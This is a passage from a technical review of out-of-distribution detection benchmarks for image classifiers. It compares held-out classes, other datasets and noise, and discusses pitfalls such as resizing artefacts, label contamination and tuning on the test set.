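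DEXTER had an advantage in these tests because its designers also designed the environments and its statistics include the property that changes. It did much worse on some older tests. In Cartpole with severe anomalies, such as a strong constant force or a large change in the effect of the agent's actions, DEXTER's AUROCs were only 0.55 to 0.71, while PEDM's were 0.90 to 1.00. For minor anomalies on the same task, DEXTER scored 0.72 to 0.76 and beat PEDM in four of five cases. Nasvytis and his co-authors suggested combining the two detectors but did not test this.

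## Other datasets and held-out classes in image recognition

A deployed image classifier will often receive photographs of things outside its training classes, but rarely random pixels. Testers take such photographs either from another dataset, such as pictures of rooms and landscapes for an object classifier, or from classes of the same dataset held out of training, as open-set researchers do. Both sets of images show unknown categories, but images from held-out classes come from the same collection as the training data.

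### Why held-out classes leave less to detect

Photographs from another dataset differ from the training images in category and in many other ways, such as framing, typical backgrounds, cameras and traces of resizing. Held-out classes differ from the training classes almost only in category, because the same people collected both in the same way.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a detector can measure an image's appearance a and its content c, and that for ID images the two are independent and follow N(0,1). For OOD images the means are d_a and d_c instead, and the spread is the same. The best score is then the weighted sum d_a·a + d_c·c, with

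$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_a^2 + d_c^2}{2}}\right)$$

If another dataset differs in both appearance (d_a = 2) and content (d_c = 1), the AUROC is 0.94. For held-out classes with the same difference in content but none in appearance, it is 0.76. These are the highest AUROCs any detector could reach in this model. A real detector may ignore a difference in appearance or even rate inputs as more familiar because of it, so other datasets can sometimes be harder to detect than held-out classes.

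Held-out classes are also hard to detect because the classifier may not learn the features that distinguish them from its training classes. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds. If some are in the training half, a held-out breed will activate the same features for fur, ears and muzzles, and the activations may lack the details that set it apart from the known breeds. Withholding every second breed should therefore make a harder test than withholding all dogs, so testers should publish the list of held-out classes with the result.

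Testers who hold out classes can't use a published classifier and have to train a new one for every split. Zhang and colleagues also object that splitting a small dataset, such as CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes, makes the problem less realistic because so few categories remain. For their near-OOD tests, they prefer a second dataset from the same source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for instance, are both subsets of a larger collection, Tiny Images.

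### Noise, another dataset and held-out classes compared

Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, tested the same classifiers on other datasets, held-out classes and noise. They trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and another on 217 of the 434 scene types in the Places dataset. The first correctly labelled 78% of new images from its own classes, and the second 55%.

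Each test used 10,000 ID images and 10,000 OOD images. The noise was Gaussian, with the same mean and variance as the normalised photographs. For the other-dataset test, the ImageNet classifier received Places images and the Places classifier received ImageNet images, excluding the 18 classes that occur in both datasets. The held-out test used the half of each dataset's classes that was left out of training.

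Three of the six detectors are new here. DOC sets a separate confidence threshold for each class. OpenMax models how far the most extreme training images lie from their class mean and uses this to move some of the probability to an extra "unknown" class. A one-class SVM draws a single boundary around the activations of all the training images. These are the AUROCs after ordinary training, averaged over five runs:

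| Classifier and test | Softmax confidence | DOC | ODIN | OpenMax | One-class SVM | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet: noise | 0.976 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.985 | 0.886 |
| ImageNet: other dataset | 0.823 | 0.825 | 0.906 | 0.792 | 0.828 | 0.592 |
| ImageNet: held-out classes | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.689 |
| Places: noise | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.889 | 0.992 | 0.804 | 0.996 |
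| Places: other dataset | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.499 | 0.797 | 0.624 | 0.693 |
| Places: held-out classes | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.474 | 0.625 | 0.617 | 0.714 |

Every detector scored highest on noise, and all but Mahalanobis distance scored lowest on the held-out classes. For every detector and both classifiers, the AUROC fell more when photographs from the other dataset replaced noise than when photographs from the held-out classes replaced those from the other dataset.

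(One sentence in the paper's conclusion states the trend the wrong way round. According to it, detection gets worse as the ID and OOD classes become less similar. The table shows that it generally gets worse as they become more similar.)

This order of difficulty does not always hold. Roady and colleagues also tried two other ways of training the classifiers, which makes 36 combinations of detector, training method and dataset. Noise was easier to detect than held-out classes in all 36, but the other dataset was easier than held-out classes in only 25. In five of the 11 exceptions, the AUROCs differ by less than 0.01, which could be chance, since an AUROC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.004 with this many images. The other six exceptions are all six of the results for Mahalanobis distance.

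A possible explanation is that Places photographs land near the origin in the ImageNet network's feature space, where few features are active. Unfamiliar images tended to do so in a small digit classifier whose activations Roady and colleagues plotted. If so, Places photographs may lie closer to some class mean than many ordinary ImageNet images do, much as the all-zero image lay closer to the centre of the bell curve than any typical image.

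The detectors' ranking also changes from test to test. On ImageNet, the one-class SVM came second on noise and fifth of six on held-out classes. On Places, ODIN came third on noise and last on both sets of photographs, with an AUROC slightly below chance on the held-out classes.

ODIN probably failed on Places for two reasons. First, Roady and colleagues observe that detectors based on the classifier's output did badly when the classifier was inaccurate, and the Places network mislabelled 45% of its ID images, many of them with low confidence. Second, they tuned every detector on Gaussian noise, so as not to favour either set of photographs. On Places, the tuned ODIN beat softmax confidence on noise, by 0.889 to 0.758, but lost to it on both sets of photographs, scoring 0.499 and 0.474 against 0.604 and 0.589. ODIN is identical to softmax confidence when the temperature is 1 and the pixels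 are unchanged, so tuning on noise made it worse on photographs than no tuning. The noise results also come from detectors tested on the kind of input used to tune them.

### Recognising the other dataset

One of the two alternative training methods trained the network to give all classes equal probability on "background" images. These images came from Places for the ImageNet classifier and from ImageNet for the Places classifier. In the other-dataset test, the OOD images therefore came from the same collection as the network's background training images.

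For the ImageNet classifier, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.823 to 0.910 on the other dataset, but only from 0.785 to 0.795 on held-out classes. For the Places classifier, it rose from 0.604 to 0.860 on the other dataset and from 0.589 to 0.600 on held-out classes. The network had mostly learned to recognise one particular dataset, which helped little with new classes from its own dataset.

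Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the same effect in detectors fitted after training. They fitted each detector twice and tested it on the same images both times. The first fit used other images from the same OOD dataset as the test images. The second used only images from different OOD datasets, which matches the situation of an operator who can't know where unfamiliar images will come from.

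For a linear score fitted to the classifier's activations, the average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks was 0.989 with the first fit and 0.917 with the second. Over six CIFAR-100 networks, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A simple score that used no OOD images reached 0.808 on CIFAR-100, so it beat the fitted detector when the OOD source was unknown. The usual check, holding out some images from the same OOD dataset, can't detect this problem because the held-out images come from the same collection. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the AUROC in this way.

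### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods under the same rules in their OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories outside the usual 1,000, and NINCO. The far-OOD sets are plants from iNaturalist, a collection of textures, and OpenImage-O, which contains varied web photographs. The table gives average AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The ASH detector discards most of the activations in a late layer before computing its score.

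| Detector | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
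| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

All seven detectors had higher AUROC on far-OOD images than on near-OOD images, by 0.02 to 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 to 0.21 on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by difficulty, so some gap was certain to appear there. CIFAR-10 is a fairer test of whether similarity to the training images makes detection harder, because they grouped its sets by content, and the gap there is small.

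On CIFAR-100, where the OOD datasets were also grouped by content, softmax confidence did better on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones, with an AUROC of 0.803 compared with 0.778. Several related detectors showed the same reversal. Far-OOD images such as handwritten digits and house numbers look nothing like the CIFAR-100 photographs, but the classifier isn't necessarily less confident on them.

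On ImageNet, detectors have improved much more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD images. From softmax confidence (2016) to ASH (2023), the far-OOD AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.957, closing 71% of the gap to a perfect score. The near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.760 to 0.782, closing 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because researchers designed and tested their detectors mainly on far-OOD sets. Training the classifier with AugMix, which uses mixtures of distorted images, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC to 0.822.

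### Generated near-OOD images

Mukhoti and colleagues avoid both designs and generate their OOD images from the training data. They train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a second network tries to distinguish them from real ones. They add two terms to the generator's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}} + \lambda_p\, d(x, \hat{x}) - \lambda_s\, I(\hat{x})$$

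The first new term penalises a generated image x̂ for looking different from a training image x, as measured by the distance d between their activations in a separate network. The second rewards disagreement among several trained classifiers. If p_t is the probability distribution that classifier t gives for the image, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and H is the entropy, then

$$I(\hat{x}) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

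Suppose three classifiers each assign probability 1 to a different class. Each has an entropy of 0 and their average distribution has an entropy of ln 3, so I is about 1.10. I is 0 if all three are certain of the same class, or if all three spread their probability evenly over the classes. For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues keep only images with I between 0.4 and 0.8, to exclude images that still show a known class or have become too strange.

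AUROC was much lower on the generated images than on photographs. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, it was 0.790 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and 0.564 with the generated images. The ImageNet experiment used softmax confidence from four vision transformers and compared the generated images with ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because an older classifier had confidently mislabelled them. The best of the four transformers scored 0.907 on ImageNet-O and 0.827 on the generated images.

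All four transformers ranked in the same order on both sets. Mukhoti and colleagues report broadly the same order of models across their experiments, and they suggest that testers might not need a separate OOD dataset. The ImageNet evidence for this is weak, because the four transformers are larger and smaller versions of one design, and the larger ones would probably score higher on most tests.

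The generated images contain patches of known objects in the wrong arrangement, and Mukhoti and colleagues concede that they may not look like anything real. The quantity I is highest when the classifiers are each confident but contradict one another. Selecting images with high I therefore favours those on which any single classifier is confident, so softmax confidence is likely to fail on them because of how they were chosen.

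The generated images do share something with real unfamiliar photographs, however. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 network to be uncertain on generated images, its AUROC on the real photographs in Tiny ImageNet rose from 0.795 to 0.844. Using CIFAR-10 images instead raised it only to 0.831.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Since then, classifiers have changed more than detectors have. Many now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a very broad collection of images. Zhang and colleagues included two early examples. CLIP, which compares images with written class names, clearly improved far-OOD detection, but its near-OOD results were inconclusive. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, improved both kinds of detection.

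The best recent figures come from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They tested 21 detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. For their most accurate classifier, a large vision transformer named EVA02-L, the table shows the result from the best detector for each test set. The last row is their own test set.

| OOD set | Group in OpenOOD | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
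| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-hard | Near | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| NINCO | Near | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.988 | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 0.941 | 21.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | None | 0.842 | 65.0% |

On the five OpenOOD sets, the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC has narrowed to about 0.03, from 0.18 for ASH on the ResNet-50. The two near-OOD sets now average 0.947 and the three far-OOD sets 0.976, and NINCO is now easier than textures. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement because the new results use the best detector for each set, which an operator can't choose after seeing the scores.

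A larger problem is that the near-OOD categories may not be new to the network. EVA02-L was trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21k before its final training on the usual thousand classes, and Zhang and colleagues describe the 980 categories of SSB-hard as a selection from ImageNet-21k. The network has therefore probably learned to recognise many of them already, so SSB-hard is not a set of held-out classes for it. This may not matter to an operator whose unfamiliar images will also show common objects, but the result is weak evidence about categories absent from pretraining.

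The 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k all come from ImageNet's own validation set, where they were mislabelled. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the thousand ImageNet classes. Two annotators examined each image, with a third for disputes, and included it only if they could name a category for it outside those classes. They found a valid ImageNet object in 962 of the images and couldn't settle another 980.

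These images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector can't rely on differences between datasets. The best AUROC, 0.842, is far below the figures for NINCO and the far-OOD sets. The best detector reached 0.742 with ResNet-50, so the stronger network helped. At a 5% false alarm rate, DINOv3-7B, a foundation model with 6.7 billion parameters, had the lowest miss rate of the eight classifiers, but it still missed 64.4%.

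The set is probably harder than an ordinary selection of held-out classes because people had already mistaken its images for a known class. More than half of the images show a close relative of the class they were originally labelled as, such as a different breed. The set is therefore a good test of confusable categories, but it gives a pessimistic estimate of detection performance on new categories in general.

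Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with text. These models can use "negative labels", names of categories outside ImageNet's thousand classes, and flag an image that fits one of them better than it fits the names of the known classes. The best image-text model missed 51.3% of the images when a language model supplied names of close relatives for every ImageNet class, but only 6.0% when the researchers supplied the true names of the categories in the test set. The model could distinguish most of these images from the known classes only when it had the right names, which an operator facing unknown categories doesn't have.

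Some of the highest recent averages come only from other datasets, so they don't measure this gap. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, report an average AUROC of 0.978 on ImageNet with a detector based on CLIP. The average covers iNaturalist, textures and two collections of scenes. Their detector also keeps learning from unlabelled test images, and a test set from one collection may give it many similar examples. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same four sources.

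### Plankton, bubbles and house numbers

These design differences matter in marine monitoring. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, used images from Daya Bay in southern China. Automatic monitoring there is meant to detect species such as jellyfish, whose blooms can clog a power plant's cooling system, but the camera also records many species of less interest, bubbles and debris.

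Han and colleagues took 54 of the dataset's 92 categories as ID. They held out 26 categories of other plankton as near-OOD and 12 categories of bubbles, fragments and particles as far-OOD. They also tested on seven outside datasets, including images of house numbers, textures and scenes. The bubbles make the benchmark unusually informative because they were photographed with the same camera as the plankton but are not plankton.

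They trained nine networks from scratch and tested 22 detectors. "Residual" in the table is ViM without the logits.

| Detector | AUROC: other plankton | AUROC: bubbles and particles | AUROC: outside datasets | Miss rate on other plankton at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViM | 0.963 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 23.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.981 | 32.9% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.944 | 0.935 | 0.876 | 35.3% |
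| Mahalanobis | 0.934 | 0.967 | 1.000 | 44.6% |
| Residual | 0.905 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 56.9% |

On other plankton, Residual misses more than twice as many images as ViM, and softmax confidence beats both Residual and Mahalanobis distance. Testing only on the outside datasets would not reveal these differences. Three detectors look practically perfect there, with no reason to prefer one of them, and softmax confidence looks like the worst of the five.

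Softmax confidence reverses the usual order of difficulty, doing worst on the outside datasets and best on the other plankton. Han and colleagues attribute its weakness on outside images to overconfidence. The distance-based scores do best on the outside datasets and worst on the other plankton. ViM does better than Residual on the other plankton, and because both results come from the same type of network, the difference is probably due to the logits that ViM adds.

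The first two groups matter most for the monitoring station, because its camera won't photograph house numbers. At a 1% false alarm rate, ViM would miss 64% of the other plankton and 46% of the bubbles and particles, but only 0.14% of the outside images.

Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Han and colleagues used the test results to choose the best network for each detector. ViM's figure for other plankton comes from a DenseNet-169 and the rest of its figures from a DenseNet-201, so a station that installed either network should expect a lower AUROC on at least one group.

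## Surface cues, mislabelled examples and leaked tuning data

A set of unfamiliar images tests the detection of new categories only if category is the main difference between it and the ID images, its labels are correct, and nobody has tuned the detector on that kind of input. Widely used tests have broken all of these conditions. A surface cue is a property, such as sharpness, that distinguishes the OOD images from the ID images but is unrelated to the intended difference in category. Surface cues usually raise the AUROC, as does tuning on the type of input used in the test. Contamination, meaning ID content in a set labelled OOD, usually lowers it.

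### Resizing artefacts in CIFAR tests

CIFAR images have only 32 × 32 pixels, so testers have to shrink photographs from other collections before using them. Good software sets each new pixel to the average of the old pixels it replaces. Software that copies just one of the old pixels preserves the photograph's fine grain as abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. When a 256 × 256 image shrinks to CIFAR size, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones. If the grain varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging divides its standard deviation by 8, while copying leaves it unchanged.

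Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found artificial noise of this general kind in two of the most popular OOD sets for CIFAR-10, the resized LSUN scenes and ImageNet photographs that Liang, Li and Srikant had released. They blamed an incorrect resizing procedure. To show how much the noise gave away, they built a detector without any neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

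$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

and scores an image by how far this total lies from the average for the training images. They then made new versions of both sets with a correct resizing function.

The table compares this smoothness score with three real detectors. The rotation detector uses a network trained to recognise an image's rotation and shift. CSI, the paper's own method, trains a network to match altered copies of the same image but treat rotated copies as different.

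| OOD set for CIFAR-10 | Smoothness score | Softmax confidence | Rotation detector | CSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSUN, original | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.975 |
| LSUN, corrected | 0.441 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.903 |
| ImageNet, original | 0.905 | 0.883 | 0.942 | 0.976 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 0.528 | 0.874 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.858 | 0.823 | 0.892 |
| House numbers | 0.859 | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.998 |

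On both original sets, the smoothness score beat softmax confidence. The faulty images also changed the ranking of the real detectors, with the rotation detector beating softmax confidence on both original sets but doing worse on both corrected ones. This comparison isn't quite even, because only the softmax network was trained on class labels. The corrected sets also contain different photographs, so part of each drop may come from their subjects rather than the resizing.

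Images of house numbers are naturally smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles, so the smoothness score easily separates the two sets too, even without resizing errors. A high AUROC on house numbers is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises new objects.

### The trivial-detector check

The same check works for any test set. The tester picks a property that should be irrelevant, such as message length, file size, brightness or average token frequency, and uses it alone as the detector score. If the AUROC is high or far below 0.5, the test set is suspect. It also helps to try the property's distance from its ID average, as Tack and colleagues did, because some OOD inputs may be unusually long and others unusually short.

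With 500 ID and 500 OOD inputs, an irrelevant property gives an AUROC between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of samples. Someone who tests twenty such properties should therefore expect one to fall slightly outside that range by chance.

Length could easily mislead the retailer's engineers, because tool results make the held-out conversations longer. Let L be the logarithm of a conversation's length, rescaled to follow N(0,1) for ordinary conversations and N(1.25,1) for tool-using ones. Suppose the detector's score is 0.8L + 0.6ε, where ε is N(0,1) noise unrelated to the content. The score then follows N(0,1) on ordinary conversations and N(1,1) on tool-using ones, which gives the AUROC of 0.76 that the engineers measured. Ranking conversations by length alone would give 0.81. If the engineers compared only conversations of equal length, the detector's AUROC would be 0.50.

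Matching the lengths is a useful second step because a high trivial AUROC doesn't prove that the detector relies on the cue. The cue may also be legitimate. If tool-using conversations are also longer in deployment, a detector that relies on length can still flag them. But the engineers couldn't expect it to notice a new task with short conversations.

A low trivial AUROC rules out only the property tested. Smoothness doesn't separate the corrected LSUN images from CIFAR-10, but the two datasets may differ in framing, colour or compression. Lee and Kang's experiments showed that a fitted detector can learn to recognise one particular dataset well.

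### ImageNet-OOD and the gains of newer detectors

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to build a set of images that look much like the ID images but belong to different categories. They took the images from ImageNet-21k because its makers collected it in the same way as the usual thousand classes. They removed those classes along with every broader or narrower category, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ID class "ice cream". They also removed all living things because ImageNet's hierarchy handles them inconsistently. For example, it doesn't place cattle under "herbivore".

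Some of the remaining categories were too hard to tell apart by eye. A viola looks like a violin, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver. The researchers spent 20 hours choosing 637 distinguishable classes and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, and the table gives average AUROCs for seven of the detectors. Max-Logit uses the largest logit without the softmax step, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's activations and a class's weights. OpenImage-O's photographs come from outside ImageNet. In the last column, sketches of known ImageNet classes replace the ID photographs, so a detector that responded only to new categories would score well above 0.5.

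| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.380 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ASH beat softmax confidence by 0.055 on OpenImage-O but lost to it by 0.003 on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's lead of 0.043 on OpenImage-O also disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beat softmax confidence by more than 0.009. In the last column, every detector's AUROC is below 0.5, so each one tended to score a sketch of a familiar object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. Softmax confidence did so least often.

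Even Max-Logit's small gain had little to do with new objects. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that Max-Logit and softmax confidence ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. The gain came from ID photographs that the classifier got wrong, which Max-Logit scored as more familiar. This raises the AUROC for new categories but makes Max-Logit less useful to an operator who wants a warning before the classifier makes a mistake. When the researchers counted misclassified ID images as inputs to flag, softmax confidence scored 0.869 and Max-Logit 0.841.

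The results suggest that much of the progress on earlier test sets came from sensitivity to appearance. They don't prove it, because ImageNet-OOD also differs from OpenImage-O in subject matter. Most obviously, it has no plants or animals. The poor figures for Mahalanobis distance may also be specific to these networks and this version of the formula. In the 2026 tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, newer variants that first rescale every activation vector to the same length were the best detectors for six of eight classifiers, though by small margins.

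Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also tested detectors on five networks with random weights. They argued that any detector built on such a network should have an AUROC of about 0.5, because the network has learned nothing about objects. The AUROC was about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but above 0.5 on blurred ImageNet photographs and below it on noisy ones. The researchers interpreted this as a failure of the detectors. That seems too harsh for Mahalanobis distance, which still requires fitting means and a covariance to real ID images, and blurring changes the statistics of an image. However, the method is very useful for checking a test set. If a detector built on an untrained network can separate the ID and OOD images, simple image statistics are enough to separate them.

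Rozumnyi and colleagues still suspect that ImageNet-OOD and NINCO contain surface cues, because neither dataset's images come from the process that produced the ID photographs.

### ID objects in OOD test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues define an image as OOD for ImageNet if it contains no object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background. To see how well existing test sets met this definition, they drew 400 random images from each and looked at them one by one, leaving out the few that they couldn't decide. These are the shares that showed an ID object, for seven of the twelve sets they examined:

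| OOD set | Images showing an ID object | Ceiling on AUROC | Lowest miss rate at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 54% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 40% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 24% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 | 2% |

Sampling error on the Places figure is about five percentage points either way. "Places" here means 50 scene types that earlier researchers selected because they seemed absent from ImageNet.

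Some contamination is categorical, meaning that the whole category overlaps with an ID class. For example, Places has a "hayfield" category and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Other cases are incidental. The "striped" category in Textures includes zebras, and photographs of table knives often show a plate.

The last two columns follow from the rule for pooled test sets. If a share c of the OOD set is really ID, then

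$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-c)\,A_{\mathrm{OOD}} + c\,A_{\mathrm{ID}}$$

where A_OOD is the AUROC for the genuine OOD inputs and A_ID the AUROC for the mislabelled ones, both measured against the same ID inputs. A perfect detector has A_OOD = 1. If the mislabelled inputs come from the same distribution as the ID inputs, nothing can separate the two groups, and A_ID is 0.5. The AUROC of a perfect detector is therefore

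$$(1-c) + \frac{c}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same detector flags 5% of the mislabelled inputs and misses the other 95%, so its miss rate is 0.95c.

Real detectors can exceed this ceiling because the mislabelled images are not a random sample of ID images. The best detector for EVA02-L, the large vision transformer in the previous section, reached 0.927 on SSB-hard. With c = 0.416, even a detector that was perfect on the genuine OOD images would need an A_ID of 0.82 to reach that score. If the audit's estimate is right, the detector must have scored most of the images with ImageNet objects as unfamiliar, which raised its AUROC. One likely reason is that many of these objects are small or half hidden. Another is that the network had already learned finer categories from ImageNet-21k. SSB-hard includes "rainbow lorikeet", for instance, which is a finer category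 than ImageNet's "lorikeet".

### Why contamination penalises better classifiers

Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat that isn't in ImageNet, with oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the photograph to be classed as in-distribution, so the test recorded a miss. The weaker ResNet-50 labelled the scene a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test recorded a correct detection.

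Enough mislabelled images like this one can give a weak classifier a higher AUROC than a strong one. Suppose the strong classifier's softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0.95 on the genuine OOD images and 0.50 on the mislabelled ones, whose objects it recognises. Suppose the weak classifier reaches 0.80 on the genuine images and 0.70 on the mislabelled ones, because it often fails to recognise their objects and so has low confidence. At the contamination level of Places (59.5%), the strong classifier scores 0.405 × 0.95 + 0.595 × 0.50 = 0.68, and the weak one scores 0.74.

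Contamination also shrinks the differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the miss rate on a vision transformer fell by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained in-distribution objects.

Testers could disagree about whether the flying fox should count as contamination. A wildlife camera operator would probably want an alarm for an unknown animal, even with fruit behind it. The strict definition suits a classifier that may name any object in the picture. For other uses, the tester could remove categorical contamination and report incidental cases separately.

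### Finding mislabelled inputs

The basic check is to inspect a random sample of the OOD set and report the share of ID inputs. If a sample of 400 contains none, the true share is probably below 0.75%, which lowers the maximum achievable AUROC by less than 0.004. Inspecting only the inputs the detector scores as most familiar finds errors faster. But removing only the errors found this way would artificially raise the AUROC, because it deletes the detector's worst results and keeps mislabelled inputs that happened to score as unfamiliar.

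People also make mistakes when labelling images. Before Rozumnyi and colleagues built their test set, a relabelling project had marked 474 ImageNet validation images as showing no ImageNet class. On closer inspection, 41.6% of them did show one, and another 15.2% were unclear.

Their 655 confirmed OOD images are contamination in the opposite direction, since all of them are in the standard ID set of 50,000. At 1.3% of the set, they hardly affect AUROC, but they can lower the measured detection rate at a strict threshold. Suppose a perfect detector scores all 655 above every true ID image, and a tester sets the threshold to flag 1% of the supposed ID set. All 500 flagged images are then OOD, and the threshold is too high to catch the other 155, or 24%. The detector would also miss about the same share of new OOD images with similar scores.

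A more extreme labelling error is to use a class from the training data as the OOD set. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this error after a detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326. The OOD set consisted of memos, but the model had trained on memos, and the detector's definition of normal data included them. Retraining without memos raised the detector's AUROC to 0.911 and that of ordinary Mahalanobis distance from 0.555 to 0.937.

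Balachandran proposes a test for this error that requires no retraining. It compares the detectors with a simple linear classifier that is given the OOD labels. If the classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly while no detector fitted to ID data exceeds an AUROC of 0.65, the tester should suspect a leaked class. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean cases, though all 52 cases came from four networks. Among 24 standard pairs of datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD, which Balachandran considers difficult but not leaked. This result is reassuring only about leaked classes, because the test can't find other errors such as oranges in the background. Comparing the list of OOD classes with the list of training classes would have caught the memos with almost no effort.

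Establishing what was in the training data is much harder for a language model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examined a method that infers whether a model trained on a set of texts by comparing them with texts the model has not seen. The method produced many false positives when the two sets differed in distribution, and an OOD set differs from ID texts by design.

### Tuning on the test's own type of input

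Most detectors have settings to choose, such as ODIN's temperature. Choosing the values that work best on the OOD test set inflates the result.

Part of the gain is luck. With 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.04. If 20 independent settings all have a true AUROC of 0.60, the best measured AUROC among them will be about 0.67 on average. Measuring the chosen setting again on fresh inputs of the same type removes this upward bias.

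Tuning a detector on one type of OOD input can produce a setting that suits only that type. Suppose a detector combines two independent scores that each follow N(0,1) on ID inputs. One type of OOD input raises only the first score by 2, and another raises only the second by 2. Weighting the scores equally gives an AUROC of 0.84 on either type. Tuning on the first type puts all the weight on the first score, which raises the AUROC to 0.92 on that type but lowers it to 0.50 on the second. Testing on held-out inputs of the first type would still give about 0.92, so it wouldn't reveal the drop.

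Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a protocol with three datasets to prevent this:

1. Train the classifier or other model on the ID dataset alone.
2. Choose the threshold and any other free parameters so that the detector separates held-back ID inputs from a first OOD dataset.
3. Measure accuracy on new ID inputs and a second OOD dataset, in equal numbers, without changing anything.

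They repeated this for 308 combinations of three datasets, drawn from seven image collections and two kinds of noise, and compared the results with 46 ordinary tests that used the same OOD dataset for tuning and testing. The clearest case was a network trained to tell the ID dataset from the first OOD dataset. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on those two and 68% on the third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors with more freedom to adapt to the first OOD dataset generally lost the most accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

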